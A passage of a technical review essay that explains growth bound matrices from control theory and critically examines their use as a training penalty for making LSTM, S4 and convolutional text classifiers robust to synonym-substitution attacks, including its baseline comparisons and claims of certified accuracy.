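with the derivatives taken at a point between x and y. The term for coordinate i is at most L_ii ρ_i, because x_i − y_i is positive and equal to ρ_i. In the other coordinates the differences can have either sign, so only absolute values give a safe limit, L_ij ρ_j. Adding the disturbance gives a total below the rate at which ρ_i itself grows. The difference therefore cannot cross the limit. Letting the small constant shrink to zero completes the proof. Reissig and colleagues credit the comparison result to a 1970 book by Wolfgang Walter, which states it without proof.

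Kapela and Zgliczynski prove a similar result by considering a very short time h. Over this time, coordinate i of the difference is multiplied by about 1 + h·∂f_i/∂x_i, apart from the influence of the other coordinates. This factor is positive for small enough h, no matter how negative the derivative is, so taking its absolute value doesn't change it and the derivative keeps its minus sign.

A discrete-time map has no such short steps. Discretising the equation dh/dt = −10h with step size 1 by the formula for the S4 layer gives a new state that is (1 − 5)/(1 + 5) ≈ −0.67 times the old one. The difference between two states therefore switches sign and shrinks to two thirds of its size. The value −0.67 correctly bounds the signed derivative, but using it as a growth factor would give the difference a negative size. The growth factor must be 0.67, so a bound for a network's state transition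 needs absolute values everywhere.

The continuous-time bound ignores the signs of off-diagonal entries, just as the recursion for networks ignores signs, and this can make it very loose. For the undisturbed oscillator, L = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], so the bound for a box with half-widths of 0.1 grows by the factor e^τ in both coordinates. After one full swing (τ = 2π), every trajectory is back where it started, so the true half-widths are 0.1 again, but the bound is 53.5.

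### Building a finite model

Reissig and colleagues use growth bounds to design controllers automatically. They divide the state space into small boxes, called cells, and choose a finite list of inputs. For each cell and input, the program computes the trajectory from the cell's centre, draws a box with half-widths β(r, u) around the trajectory's endpoint, and records every cell that this box touches as a possible successor. The cells and their possible successors form a finite graph. A search algorithm then looks for a rule that assigns an input to each cell and completes the task whichever successor occurs. Since the graph includes every move the real system can make, the rule also works for the differential equation. The graph usually includes impossible moves too, and if there are too many, the search fails even when a good controller exists.

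One of their examples is a vehicle that must patrol between two places in a maze. It has three state coordinates (two for position and one for heading), about 91,000 cells and 49 inputs. In this case the formula reduces to

β(r, u) = r + τ · a(u) · r_3 · (1, 1, 0)

where r_3 is the uncertainty in the heading and a(u) grows with speed and steering angle. An uncertain heading makes the position less certain, but nothing makes the heading itself less certain. A cell has half-widths of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.09. At the highest speed and sharpest steering in the list, these become 0.129, 0.129 and 0.09 after one time step of 0.3. A single factor for the maximum norm, computed from the same matrix, gives 0.132 for all three, which makes the heading interval 47 per cent wider. It also measures positions and angles on one scale, although they have different units.

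The program built a graph with 37.3 million transitions in 2.25 seconds and found a controller in another 0.54 seconds. Reissig and colleagues then replaced L(u) with one matrix that covers all the inputs, so the margin for the fastest, sharpest turn applied even to slow, straight driving. The graph grew by only 16 per cent, to 43.3 million transitions, but no controller could solve the task on it.

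The earlier method in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (Zamani, Pola and colleagues, 2010) bounds the distance between trajectories with a single norm. For a similar vehicle with a simpler task, Reissig and colleagues quote times of 13,509 seconds to build that method's model and 535 seconds to find the controller. Those runs used an older processor and different software, so the tighter bound explains only part of the difference in running time.

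The main obstacle is dimension, because each additional state coordinate multiplies the number of grid cells. For an aircraft landing, also with three state coordinates, a grid of 210 × 210 × 210 cells led to about 9.4 billion transitions and took 674 seconds. This difficulty comes from the method's use of a grid, which the growth bound itself does not need.

### Estimating the bound from data

The formula requires the equation for f, which engineers often lack. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, estimate a growth bound from observed trajectories instead. For each cell and input they assume the form

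β(r) = θ_1 r + θ_2

with a nonnegative matrix θ_1 and vector θ_2. An optimiser makes the sum of all their entries as small as possible, while requiring the bound to hold for every sampled trajectory with a safety margin to spare. The margin covers trajectories that nobody sampled. Its size depends on a Lipschitz constant of the system, and the number of samples depends on the desired confidence.

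On a power grid model with three state coordinates, the method used 3,290 trajectories for each pair of cell and input. The resulting controller worked from 230,760 cells, 91 per cent of those covered by the controller built from the formula with known f. A competing method without the safety margin accepted 1,079 cells that the formula had rejected, and Kazemi and colleagues showed that its controller could fail from one of them. When they built the graph directly from the estimated Lipschitz constant, the controller covered only 79 per cent.

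The stated confidence of 99 per cent may not hold, because Kazemi and colleagues also estimate the Lipschitz constant from samples. This estimate is guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples. If it is too low, the safety margin is too small.

Another variant extends the growth bound to systems whose rate of change also depends on past states. *Switching Controller Synthesis for Delay Hybrid Systems under Perturbations* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2021) uses it to design controllers for systems such as a water heater with long pipes.

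### From differential equations to network steps

The growth bound matrix for text classifiers keeps the component-wise derivative limits over a whole domain but drops the evolution over time. L limits the derivatives of a rate of change, and e^{Lτ} gives the resulting limits after a time τ. Bouri and Saoud limit the derivatives of a single network step directly, with absolute values on the diagonal as well, so their matrix corresponds to e^{Lτ} rather than to L. In the two-coordinate example, the entries of e^L limit the derivatives of the map from the state at time 0 to the state at time 1, so e^L is a growth bound matrix for that map.

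In control, the formula covers any length of time because multiplying τ by k raises e^{Lτ} to the power k. In a recurrent network, the matrix covers only one step, so bounding the change over a whole text requires the recursion for |Δh_t|. A growth bound also mainly compares different starting states under the same input, whereas a word substitution attack keeps the starting state fixed and changes the inputs, so the altered words act more like the disturbance w.

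Bouri and Saoud adapt the step that bounds an LSTM's cell state from a 2021 book on interval reachability by Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, which they cite. They do not cite Reissig and colleagues, so their citations show that they drew on work in interval reachability, but not that they drew directly on the 2015 theorem.

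## How a growth bound matrix is computed and penalised in training

Bouri and Saoud define the growth bound matrix for any function F that turns input vectors from a domain X into output vectors. A matrix M is a growth bound matrix (GBM) for F if

|∂F_i/∂x_j(x)| ≤ M_ij

for every output i, every input coordinate j and every point x in X. Their Proposition 1 then limits the effect of any change δ. If x and x + δ both lie in X,

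F_i(x) − Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| ≤ F_i(x + δ) ≤ F_i(x) + Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

This is the component-wise bound from the first section, and the same mean value argument proves it. The proposition omits the condition that X must contain the segment between the two points, but this holds for the LSTM because X is a box.

A function with bounded derivatives has many GBMs, since raising any entry of M gives another valid one. The tightest contains the exact maximum absolute value of each derivative, but exact maxima can take a lot of computation to find. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, recall that even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, finding the largest possible sum of a gradient's absolute entries is NP-complete. They therefore compute lower and upper bounds on every entry of a feed-forward network's Jacobian, valid over a ball around one input. *LipBaB* (2021) starts from similar intervals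 for ReLU networks and replaces each with its largest absolute value. The resulting matrix is a GBM, although the paper doesn't call it one, and a norm of it is used as a Lipschitz constant. Bouri and Saoud compute such matrices for recurrent layers and add them to the training loss.

### The loss

Training minimises

(1 − β) · (cross-entropy) + β · Σ_ij M_ij

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between fitting the labels and lowering the sensitivity. *S-GBT* leaves out the factor 1 − β, which makes little difference because, apart from an overall scale, β = 0.1 in the original loss corresponds to β ≈ 0.11 in the simpler one.

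The penalty adds up all the entries, so lowering any of them reduces it, whereas a Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm depends only on the largest row sum. However, the penalty gives every entry the same weight, although Proposition 1 multiplies M_ij by |δ_j|. An entry for a coordinate in which synonyms hardly differ is therefore penalised as heavily as one for a coordinate in which they differ widely.

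The sum also grows with the size of the matrix, so the same β can penalise one network much more heavily than another. Bouri and Saoud tested different values of β for each architecture and found that the architectures responded differently.

The penalty doesn't use the correct labels. If the ranges that define X stay fixed, it doesn't use the texts either and depends only on the network's weights. The GBM penalty keeps adjusting the weights even if every training review is already safe, whereas interval training stops adjusting them for a review once its worst case has a comfortable margin.

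### The derivatives of one LSTM step

For the LSTM, F is a single step. Its input is the word vector v_t, the previous hidden state h_{t−1} and the previous cell state c_{t−1}, joined into one vector, and its output is the new hidden state h_t. With 300-dimensional word vectors and 64 hidden units, M has 64 rows and 300 + 64 + 64 = 428 columns, or 27,392 entries.

Consider one hidden unit k, and write a_f, a_i, a_g and a_o for its four pre-activations, the weighted sums that go into the forget gate, the input gate, the candidate update and the output gate. The unit's new hidden value is

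h_t = σ(a_o) · tanh(c_t), with c_t = σ(a_f) · c_{t−1} + σ(a_i) · tanh(a_g)

By the product rule, its derivative with respect to coordinate j of the word vector is

∂h_t/∂v_j = (Θ_o)_kj · σ′(a_o) · tanh(c_t) + σ(a_o) · tanh′(c_t) · ∂c_t/∂v_j

The first term is the effect of the word on the output gate, and the second is its effect on the cell value. The second term needs the derivative of the cell value:

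∂c_t/∂v_j = (Θ_f)_kj · σ′(a_f) · c_{t−1} + (Θ_i)_kj · σ′(a_i) · tanh(a_g) + (Θ_g)_kj · σ(a_i) · tanh′(a_g)

These three terms correspond to the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate update. Only the first contains the old cell value.

The block for the previous hidden state has the same form, with the weights U in place of Θ. The block for the previous cell state is simpler, because c_{t−1} enters only through the product with the forget gate:

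∂h_t/∂c_{t−1} = σ(a_o) · σ(a_f) · tanh′(c_t)

### From input ranges to limits

The algorithm starts from a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of v_t, h_{t−1} and c_{t−1}. Bouri and Saoud call these three boxes V, H and C. The computation then has five steps:

1. Bound each pre-activation from the ranges of v_t and h_{t−1}, as interval training does.
2. Bound σ, tanh and their derivatives. For σ and tanh, the ends of the pre-activation's interval again give the limits. The derivatives σ′ and tanh′ peak at zero and fall off on both sides. Their minimum is therefore at one of the ends, and their maximum is at zero if the interval contains zero and at one of the ends otherwise.
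3. Multiply and add these intervals to bound ∂c_t/∂v_j and ∂c_t/∂h_j.
4. Bound the new cell value c_t, and from it tanh(c_t) and tanh′(c_t).
5. Multiply and add again to get an interval for each derivative of h_t, and enter the larger of its two absolute limits in M.

In step 4, Bouri and Saoud compute c_t at the centre of the three boxes and then allow for the largest possible deviation from it:

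c_t = (value at the centre) ± (A·width of V + B·width of H + D·width of C)

A, B and D contain the limits on the absolute derivatives of c_t with respect to the word, the hidden state and the old cell state. Bouri and Saoud's printed formula uses the full width of each box, which is valid but makes the range of deviations twice as large as necessary, because no point in a box is further from the centre than half the width.

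The pseudocode also contains a circular step, because the routine that bounds A requires the range of c_t, and computing that range requires A. An implementation can omit that input, because ∂c_t/∂v_j depends only on the old cell value, and C already gives that value's range.

### A one-unit LSTM from start to finish

Take an LSTM with one hidden unit and one-dimensional word vectors. All four gates have Θ = 1, U = 0.5 and b = 0, so they share the pre-activation a = v + 0.5h. Let v lie in [−0.5, 0.5] and both h and c, the old hidden and cell values, in [−1, 1]. Steps 1 and 2 give these ranges:

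| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 1 |
| σ(a) | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| σ′(a) | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| tanh(a) | −0.762 | 0.762 |
| tanh′(a) | 0.420 | 1 |

In step 3, the forget-gate term of ∂c_t/∂v lies in [−0.250, 0.250], the input-gate term in [−0.190, 0.190] and the candidate term in [0.113, 0.731], so their sum lies in [−0.327, 1.171]. All these bounds are half as large for ∂c_t/∂h because U is half of Θ.

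For step 4, the cell value at the centre of the boxes is 0. The widths are 1, 2 and 2, so the deviation is at most

1.171 · 1 + 0.586 · 2 + 0.731 · 2 ≈ 3.81

The limits on c_t are therefore ±3.81. Half widths would give ±1.90, and multiplying the intervals directly, as in IBP, gives ±1.29. The wider limits matter little here because they only raise the limit on |tanh(c_t)| from 0.859 to 0.999, and tanh′(c_t) can reach its maximum of 1 in all three cases, since every interval contains zero.

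Step 5 gives the upper limit for the word derivative:

0.250 · 0.999 + 0.731 · 1.171 · 1 ≈ 1.106

The lower limit is −0.489, so the entry of M is 1.106. The entry for the old hidden value is half of this, 0.553, and the entry for the old cell value is 0.731 · 0.731 · 1 ≈ 0.534. Evaluating the exact derivatives on a fine grid of points in the box shows how loose these limits are:

| Derivative of h_t with respect to | Limit in M | Largest value on the grid |
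|---|---|---|
| word v | 1.106 | 0.451 |
| old hidden value h | 0.553 | 0.225 |
| old cell value c | 0.534 | 0.534 |

The first two limits are about 2.5 times too large because they combine values that cannot occur together. The candidate term reaches 0.731 only if σ(a) and tanh′(a) are both at their maximum, but the first requires a = 1 and the second requires a = 0. Similarly, tanh′(c_t) = 1 requires a cell value of zero, but |tanh(c_t)| is near 1 only when the cell value is far from zero. The true maximum is near v = 0.34, h = 0 and c = 0.70. The third limit is exact because all its factors can peak at the same point, where a = 1 and the old cell value cancels the new contribution.

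Part of the bound's looseness comes from giving all four gates the same weights. In a trained network the gates have different pre-activations, so they may reach their extremes together more easily, but they still depend on the same word and hidden state.

The penalty for this network is 1.106 + 0.553 + 0.534 ≈ 2.19. Halving all the weights Θ and U reduces it to 1.03, mainly because the word entry falls from 1.106 to 0.430. With β = 0.1, this lowers the penalty part of the loss by 0.116. The smaller weights therefore reduce the total loss as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.116/0.9 ≈ 0.13.

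### How the result depends on the ranges

A GBM is valid only for inputs inside V, H and C. The word vectors are known in advance, and hidden values always lie between −1 and 1, so V and H are easy to choose. The cell state's range, C, is harder to choose and can change the result by orders of magnitude. Bouri and Saoud do not state which ranges they used in training. The next table repeats the calculation for the one-unit LSTM with different ranges for the old cell value. The first row also narrows the other two ranges, to [0.2, 0.4] for the word and [0, 0.2] for the old hidden value, as one might do for a single review.

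| Range of the old cell value | Word entry of M | Largest true derivative |
|---|---|---|
| [0.6, 0.8], with v and h narrowed too | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| [−1, 1] | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| [−2.07, 2.07] | 1.30 | 0.45 |
| [−10, 10] | 2.75 | 0.45 |
| [−511, 511] | 94 | 0.45 |

The last row is the only range that is safe for every LSTM after 511 words, since each step can add almost 1 to the cell value. The computed limit grows in proportion to C because the forget-gate term contains c_{t−1} as a factor. The true derivative does not grow, because a large cell value also makes tanh′(c_t) almost zero. The algorithm does not account for this link because it bounds c_{t−1} and tanh′(c_t) separately.

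The third row shows a better way to choose C. In this network the forget gate never exceeds 0.731, and the input gate times the candidate never exceeds 0.557 in absolute value. Starting from zero, the cell value therefore stays within 0.557/(1 − 0.731) ≈ 2.07 in absolute value however long the text is, so a limit computed for this range holds at every step. The method is much less useful for a network whose forget gate can come close to 1, which is how an LSTM retains information over many steps.

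The full widths in step 4 matter more when the ranges are narrow. The interval for c_t is then short and further from zero, so tightening it also lowers the maximum of tanh′(c_t). In the first row, half widths would give an entry of 0.65 instead of 0.73.

### Extra entries in the cell-state block

With two or more units, a problem arises that does not appear in the worked example. In an LSTM, the forget gate multiplies the cell state coordinate by coordinate, so the only old cell value that affects unit k's new cell value is its own. The true derivative of h_{t,k} with respect to c_{t−1,j} is therefore zero whenever j differs from k, and the block for the old cell state is diagonal.

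The formula Bouri and Saoud give for this block, σ(a_o) · σ(a_f) · tanh′(c_t), uses only quantities from unit k, but they apply it to every column j. With 64 units, this fills all 4,096 entries of the block, although only the 64 on the diagonal should be nonzero. M is still a valid GBM, because any nonnegative number is an upper bound on zero.

Filling the block makes the bound much looser, however. If the entries in one row are 0.5 and each of the 64 old cell values changes by up to 0.1, the diagonal block limits the change in the unit's hidden value to 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05. The filled block gives a limit of 64 · 0.5 · 0.1 = 3.2, which is useless because a value between −1 and 1 cannot change by more than 2.

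The extra entries also distort training by making the penalty count each unit's product of gates 64 times, which puts much more pressure on the network to reduce that product. It can do so by keeping its forget gates or output gates closer to zero. A lower forget gate shortens the network's memory, while a lower output gate passes less of the cell state to the classifier.

The program may not follow the printed formula. Bouri and Saoud report that the entries of M add up to 96.5 for a bidirectional LSTM trained without the penalty. If that sum included 4,096 filled entries, their average could be at most 0.024. Two half-open gates have a product of 0.25, so an average that low would require tanh′(c_t) to be small for most units, which means cell values far from zero. The reported matrix is at least as likely to have left out the filled block.

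### State-space layers

The S4 layer is linear, so its derivatives are constants and the calculation needs no ranges. Bouri and Saoud take F to be the map from the word v_t and the old state h_{t−1} to the layer's output:

y_t = C(A h_{t−1} + B v_t) + D v_t = CA h_{t−1} + (CB + D) v_t

A and B are the discretised matrices from the first section, and C is now the output matrix. The GBM consists of two blocks:

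|CB + D| for the word and |CA| for the old state

with absolute values taken entry by entry. These are the exact absolute derivatives, so no smaller GBM exists, and M is valid for inputs of any size.

Suppose a layer has a single state, with continuous-time parameters A_c = −1 and B_c = 1, output parameters C = 1 and D = 0, and step size τ = 0.1. Then A = 0.95/1.05 ≈ 0.905 and B = 0.1/1.05 ≈ 0.095, so M = (0.095, 0.905). With τ = 1, the entries become 0.667 and 0.333. The larger step makes the layer give more weight to the new word and less to its previous state, but the entries sum to 1 in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

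Reducing C lowers the penalty because C multiplies both blocks, but M covers only this layer. If the next layer is linear, halving C and D while doubling that layer's weights halves the penalty without changing any score. Only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this. The LSTM has a similar problem because its matrix extends only to the hidden state, not to the final layer that computes the scores.

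### Convolutional layers

In the convolutional network, a filter of size 3 multiplies the vectors of three neighbouring words by its weights, adds a bias and applies ReLU. The network repeats this at every position in the text and keeps the largest result for each filter.

A word can be first, second or third in such a window, and each of its coordinates has a separate weight for each place. ReLU never enlarges a difference, and the maximum over positions changes by at most the largest change at any one position. The largest of the three weights in absolute value is therefore a valid entry of M. The inequality in Proposition 1 holds even where ReLU and the maximum aren't differentiable, because this argument bounds differences directly.

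The printed formula is looser because it shifts the filter by one coordinate at a time instead of one word at a time, which mixes weights that belong to different coordinates. For example, suppose a filter of size 2 has weights (0.1, 0.9) for the first word of its window and (0.2, 0.3) for the second. The limits for coordinates 1 and 2 should be 0.2 and 0.9. The printed formula gives 0.9 for both, except for coordinate 1 of the first word. In general, once the text is longer than the filter, almost every entry in a row equals the filter's largest absolute weight.

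The reported totals also don't fit the formula here. With 128 filters each of sizes 3, 4 and 5, and 512 words of 300 coordinates, M would have about 59 million entries. Bouri and Saoud report a total of 10,475 for the network without the penalty, or about 0.0002 per entry. That is implausibly small for the largest weight of a filter. The filters contain 460,800 weights, so the same total would average 0.023 per weight. This suggests that the program adds up something close to the absolute filter weights. If so, the GBM penalty for this network is close to an ordinary L1 penalty, which adds up absolute weights and has long been a standard way to keep them small.

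### The training set-up

Bouri and Saoud use pre-trained 300-dimensional word vectors, which they replace in some experiments with the 768-dimensional output of the language model BERT. They keep the word vectors frozen, so training changes only the layers after them. The distance between two synonyms is therefore fixed, and training can shrink the product M|δ| only by changing M. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, let their networks move synonyms closer together before drawing the boxes.

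All three networks use the Adam optimiser, batches of 64 texts and early stopping. Reviews have at most 512 words, and questions from the Yahoo! Answers dataset at most 256. The other settings differ:

| Setting | Bidirectional LSTM | S4 | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 64 hidden units | 256 hidden units | 128 filters, sizes 3, 4 and 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.005 for A, B, C and the step size, 0.0005 for the rest | 0.0001 |
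| Weight decay | 0.0001 | none for A, B, C and the step size, 0.01 for the rest | 0.0001 |

The S4 learning rates contradict the accompanying text, where Bouri and Saoud write that A, B, C and the step size typically need a smaller learning rate than the other parameters. Weight decay doesn't apply to C, so it discourages the loophole of shrinking C and enlarging later weights only by penalising the later weights.

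The LSTM reads each text in both directions, and the classifier uses the final hidden state from each. Bouri and Saoud therefore compute M only for the last cell in each direction. The penalty takes little computation because the amount does not depend on the length of the text, whereas interval training must carry its limits through every word.

Because all steps of an LSTM share the same weights, the matrix for the last cell is valid for every step if the ranges V, H and C are wide enough to cover them all. Lowering the matrix then makes every step less sensitive. If the ranges cover only the last step, the matrix is valid only for that step.

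In either case, the word block of the last cell describes the direct effect of a single word, which is the last word of the text in the forward direction and the first in the backward direction. The other words affect the final hidden state only through the old hidden state and the old cell state, so their effect depends on how much those two states have already changed when the last cell receives them.

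## What the growth bound matrix experiments measured and what the bound certifies

Training with the GBM penalty lowers an upper bound on the sensitivity of a single network step. Bouri and Saoud found that this made text classifiers harder to fool with the attacks they tried. They also call the resulting accuracy certified, but neither their experiments nor their matrix supports that much stronger claim.

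### The main results

The experiments used two datasets. IMDB has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. Yahoo! Answers has 1.4 million questions for training and 50,000 for testing, divided into ten topics. Bouri and Saoud measured clean accuracy on the full test sets, but attacks are slow, so they ran PWWS, the genetic attack and PSO on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. In one example attack, five replacements, including "overdue" for "belated" and "felicitations" for "congratulations", changed a classifier's output from 71% positive to 51% negative.

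The next table gives the scores for the bidirectional LSTM. Besides ordinary and interval training, it includes two other defences. ASCC trains on harmful mixtures of each word's synonym vectors. FTML, which Yang, Wang and He (2022) proposed in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, moves the vectors of synonyms closer together and pushes those of other words apart.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack | PSO |
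|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| IMDB | interval training | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| IMDB | ASCC | 84.3% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 75.5% |
| IMDB | FTML | 87.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| IMDB | GBM | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers | ordinary | 74.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | interval training | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% | 47.0% |
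| Yahoo! Answers | ASCC | 70.7% | 61.7% | 62.3% | 61.9% |
| Yahoo! Answers | FTML | 71.4% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers | GBM | 73.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.6% |

On IMDB, the GBM network's clean accuracy is 12 points higher than the interval-trained network's, and it is also more accurate under all three attacks. The advantage is smaller for the convolutional network, where GBM scored 76.3% under PWWS and interval training scored 75.9%.

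Bouri and Saoud do not include FTML in their comparison. Across both networks and both datasets, FTML outperforms GBM in six of the twelve attack columns, including PWWS and the genetic attack on IMDB. GBM does better in all four PSO columns and has higher clean accuracy throughout.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. A score of 77% on 1,000 texts has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 3.7 points. On IMDB, the GBM network leads the best other method in Bouri and Saoud's own comparison by between 0.4 and 2.6 points under PWWS and the genetic attack, and by more than 8 points under PSO.

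### Where the comparison scores come from

Bouri and Saoud compare GBM with ordinary training and four defences, on two networks and two datasets. All 80 scores for the five methods other than GBM match, to the last decimal, scores that Yang and colleagues published three years earlier. A new run on a new random sample of 1,000 texts would not reproduce them. Bouri and Saoud must therefore have copied them, either from that paper, which is not in their reference list, or from a later one that reprinted the scores.

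Bouri and Saoud copied the baseline score from Yang and colleagues, whose network differed from theirs because training could adjust its word vectors, which Bouri and Saoud froze. The rise in clean accuracy from 89.1% to 89.6% is therefore weak evidence that the penalty improves performance on unaltered text, which Bouri and Saoud list as one of its two advantages.

Yang and colleagues also trained an ordinary LSTM on frozen word vectors, which provides a closer comparison. This LSTM reached 89.4% clean accuracy but only 1.4% to 4.0% under the three attacks. The penalty therefore seems to have had little effect on clean accuracy, and freezing the vectors cannot explain the GBM network's robustness.

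Bouri and Saoud seem to have measured the training times themselves. For the bidirectional LSTM, one pass through IMDB took 25 seconds with the GBM penalty and 4 minutes 53 seconds with interval training. For the convolutional network, it took 2 seconds with the GBM penalty and 5 seconds with interval training. Yang and colleagues had reported 48 minutes for interval training of an LSTM. Bouri and Saoud therefore probably ran interval training themselves, but they do not report how accurate the resulting network was under their own attacks.

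### Which replacements the attacks could use

The attacks may not have been the same either. Yang and colleagues limited every attack to the same synonym sets, which contain at most eight neighbours of each word within a distance of 0.5. Bouri and Saoud state the same limits, but they also write that PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and PSO takes its replacements from HowNet, which describes words by basic units of meaning. They do not say whether they removed words outside the eight neighbours.

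The scores suggest that at least the PSO attack was different. For the four copied defences, accuracy under PSO is always within two points of accuracy under PWWS. For GBM on IMDB, it is 7.5 points higher with the LSTM and 8 points higher with the convolutional network. Bouri and Saoud also ran both attacks on an undefended S4 network, whose accuracy was 32.2% under PSO and 0.2% under PWWS. The copied scores for undefended networks on IMDB are below 2% under both attacks.

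The simplest explanation is that their version of PSO was weaker, perhaps because HowNet offered fewer useful replacements or the search stopped sooner. Alternatively, S4 and GBM-trained networks may resist PSO particularly well. Running PSO on an undefended LSTM in the same set-up would have settled the question. Until someone does this, the headline gain of 8.8 points over the best earlier defence is unreliable, because it comes from the PSO column.

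### S4 and BERT

The S4 experiment is the better test of the penalty, since Bouri and Saoud trained and attacked both versions of the network themselves. These are the results on IMDB:

| Test | Ordinary S4 | S4 with GBM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| PWWS | 0.2% | 49.4% |
| PSO | 32.2% | 42.6% |
| TextFooler | 3.8% | 52.6% |

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by half a point and raised accuracy under PWWS and TextFooler by about 49 points. The networks with and without the penalty faced the same attacks, so this is good evidence that the penalty makes the network harder to attack, even if the attacks differed from those in earlier work. The network is still far from robust, since fewer than half of its answers were correct under PSO.

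The sum of the entries of M also fell, from 96.50 to 45.33 for the bidirectional LSTM, from 10,475 to 4,010 for the convolutional network and from 7,375 to 4,219 for S4. Training therefore had the effect the loss was designed to produce in all three architectures.

The highest score comes from a classifier that takes the output of the language model BERT as its input. It correctly classified 92.1% of clean IMDB reviews, and 90.6% of 500 sampled reviews under attack by TextFooler. An ordinary BERT classifier scores 10.3% in the same table, but that figure and most of the others match the results of Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. The table lists the defence SAFER at 9.5%, apparently a copying error, since Li and colleagues reported 39.5%.

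Li and colleagues let TextFooler change at most 10% of the words in a review and limited the number of queries it could make. Bouri and Saoud used the attack's default settings, so the rows of the table do not all come from the same test. The table also has no score for the same classifier without the penalty, so readers cannot tell how much of the 90.6% is due to the penalty and how much to the classifier's design.

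The runner-up in that table, at 84.4%, is *Text-CRS* (2023), a randomised smoothing method. Its score is a certified accuracy on 500 altered reviews chosen because they had already fooled an undefended BERT, and it counts only the reviews that the smoothed classifier both labelled correctly and certified. GBM's 90.6% is the share of ordinary test reviews that survived one attack, so the 6.2-point gap does not show that either method is more robust.

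GBM does have one practical advantage over several of these methods. If the input ranges are fixed, its penalty needs no synonym list, so the defender does not have to guess which words the attacker will use. In Li and colleagues' tests on news topics, SAFER scored 46.6% under TextFooler when it had the attacker's synonym list and 31.8% when it did not.

### Why 84.3% is not certified accuracy

In their introduction, Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval training. Both figures come from the bidirectional LSTM's results under the PSO attack, where GBM scored 84.3% and interval training 67.6%. In the caption of their results table, they correctly describe these scores as accuracy under attack. *S-GBT* also uses "certified" when it compares its own result with a GBM score of 67.3%, which is the convolutional network's accuracy under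 PSO on Yahoo! Answers.

The label matters because the same LSTM scored 84.3% under PSO but only 76.8% under PWWS. If both attacks could choose from the same replacements, no valid method could certify more than 76.8% of the sampled reviews. If they used different replacements, 84.3% is at most an upper limit on the share that could be certified for the PSO list.

Bouri and Saoud do not compute a certificate for any individual text, and nobody has reported a lower limit on their networks' certified accuracy. It could be anywhere from zero to the lowest score under attack. Certified accuracy can be far below accuracy under attack, as it was for Jia and colleagues' LSTM with data augmentation.

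Accuracy under attack also depends on what information the attack program receives. When Li and colleagues gave TextFooler the average score over SAFER's randomly altered copies, SAFER classified 31.8% of the news texts correctly. That rose to 78.6% when TextFooler received only the share of votes for each label. The underlying classifier was no less sensitive to synonyms in the second test, but the votes were often nearly unanimous, so replacing a single word rarely changed them and the attack had little to guide its search.

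Bouri and Saoud write that lower sensitivity makes it difficult for attacks to identify effective changes. This explanation of their results also leaves open the possibility that harmful replacements are harder to find but no fewer in number. Only a certificate or an exhaustive search can determine whether there are fewer.

Bouri and Saoud also do not report the margins a certificate would need. They argue that a low GBM certifies that the original and altered texts stay in the same class, but this does not follow from their Proposition 1, which bounds only the change in a layer's output.

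### The missing rows for the cell state

For the LSTM, a proof also has to get from one cell to the whole review. Write Δh_t and Δc_t for the changes in the hidden state and the cell state after word t. The GBM consists of three blocks, M_v for the word, M_h for the old hidden state and M_c for the old cell state, and it gives

|Δh_t| ≤ M_v|δ_t| + M_h|Δh_{t−1}| + M_c|Δc_{t−1}|

Applying this inequality again at the next step also requires a bound on |Δc_t|. The GBM has no rows for the new cell state, so it does not give that bound, and the inequality cannot be extended beyond a single word.

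The missing rows are easy to derive, because Bouri and Saoud's algorithm already uses A, B and D, the limits on the new cell state's derivatives with respect to the same three inputs, on the way to M. D is diagonal and contains the upper limit of each forget gate. The mean value argument then gives

|Δc_t| ≤ A|δ_t| + B|Δh_{t−1}| + D|Δc_{t−1}|

Together, the two inequalities form the recursion from the first section, with the hidden and cell states stacked into one vector. The matrix that carries changes from one step to the next is

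[[M_h, M_c], [B, D]]

If the growth bound matrix's spectral radius is below 1, the bound levels off as the review gets longer. Every input range must be wide enough to contain its values at every step, for both the original and the altered text.

#### A calculation for one unit

The one-unit LSTM from the previous section shows what the extra rows change. These numbers are calculations for that example, not experimental results. With word weights of 1, hidden-state weights of 0.5 and a cell value between −2.07 and 2.07, the matrix is

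[[0.65, 0.53], [0.72, 0.73]]

The matrix has a spectral radius of 1.31, so the bound eventually grows by about 31 per cent per word. It soon exceeds 2, the most that a hidden value can change, and after that it gives no useful limit.

Now halve all the weights. The cell value then stays between −0.76 and 0.76, and the matrix becomes

[[0.18, 0.39], [0.23, 0.62]]

with a spectral radius of 0.77. If every word may change by up to 0.1, the change in the hidden value can never exceed 0.147. The word entry of the GBM is 0.369, so on its own it gives a limit of 0.037. That is correct if only the last word changes, but it is a quarter of the limit for a review in which every word can change.

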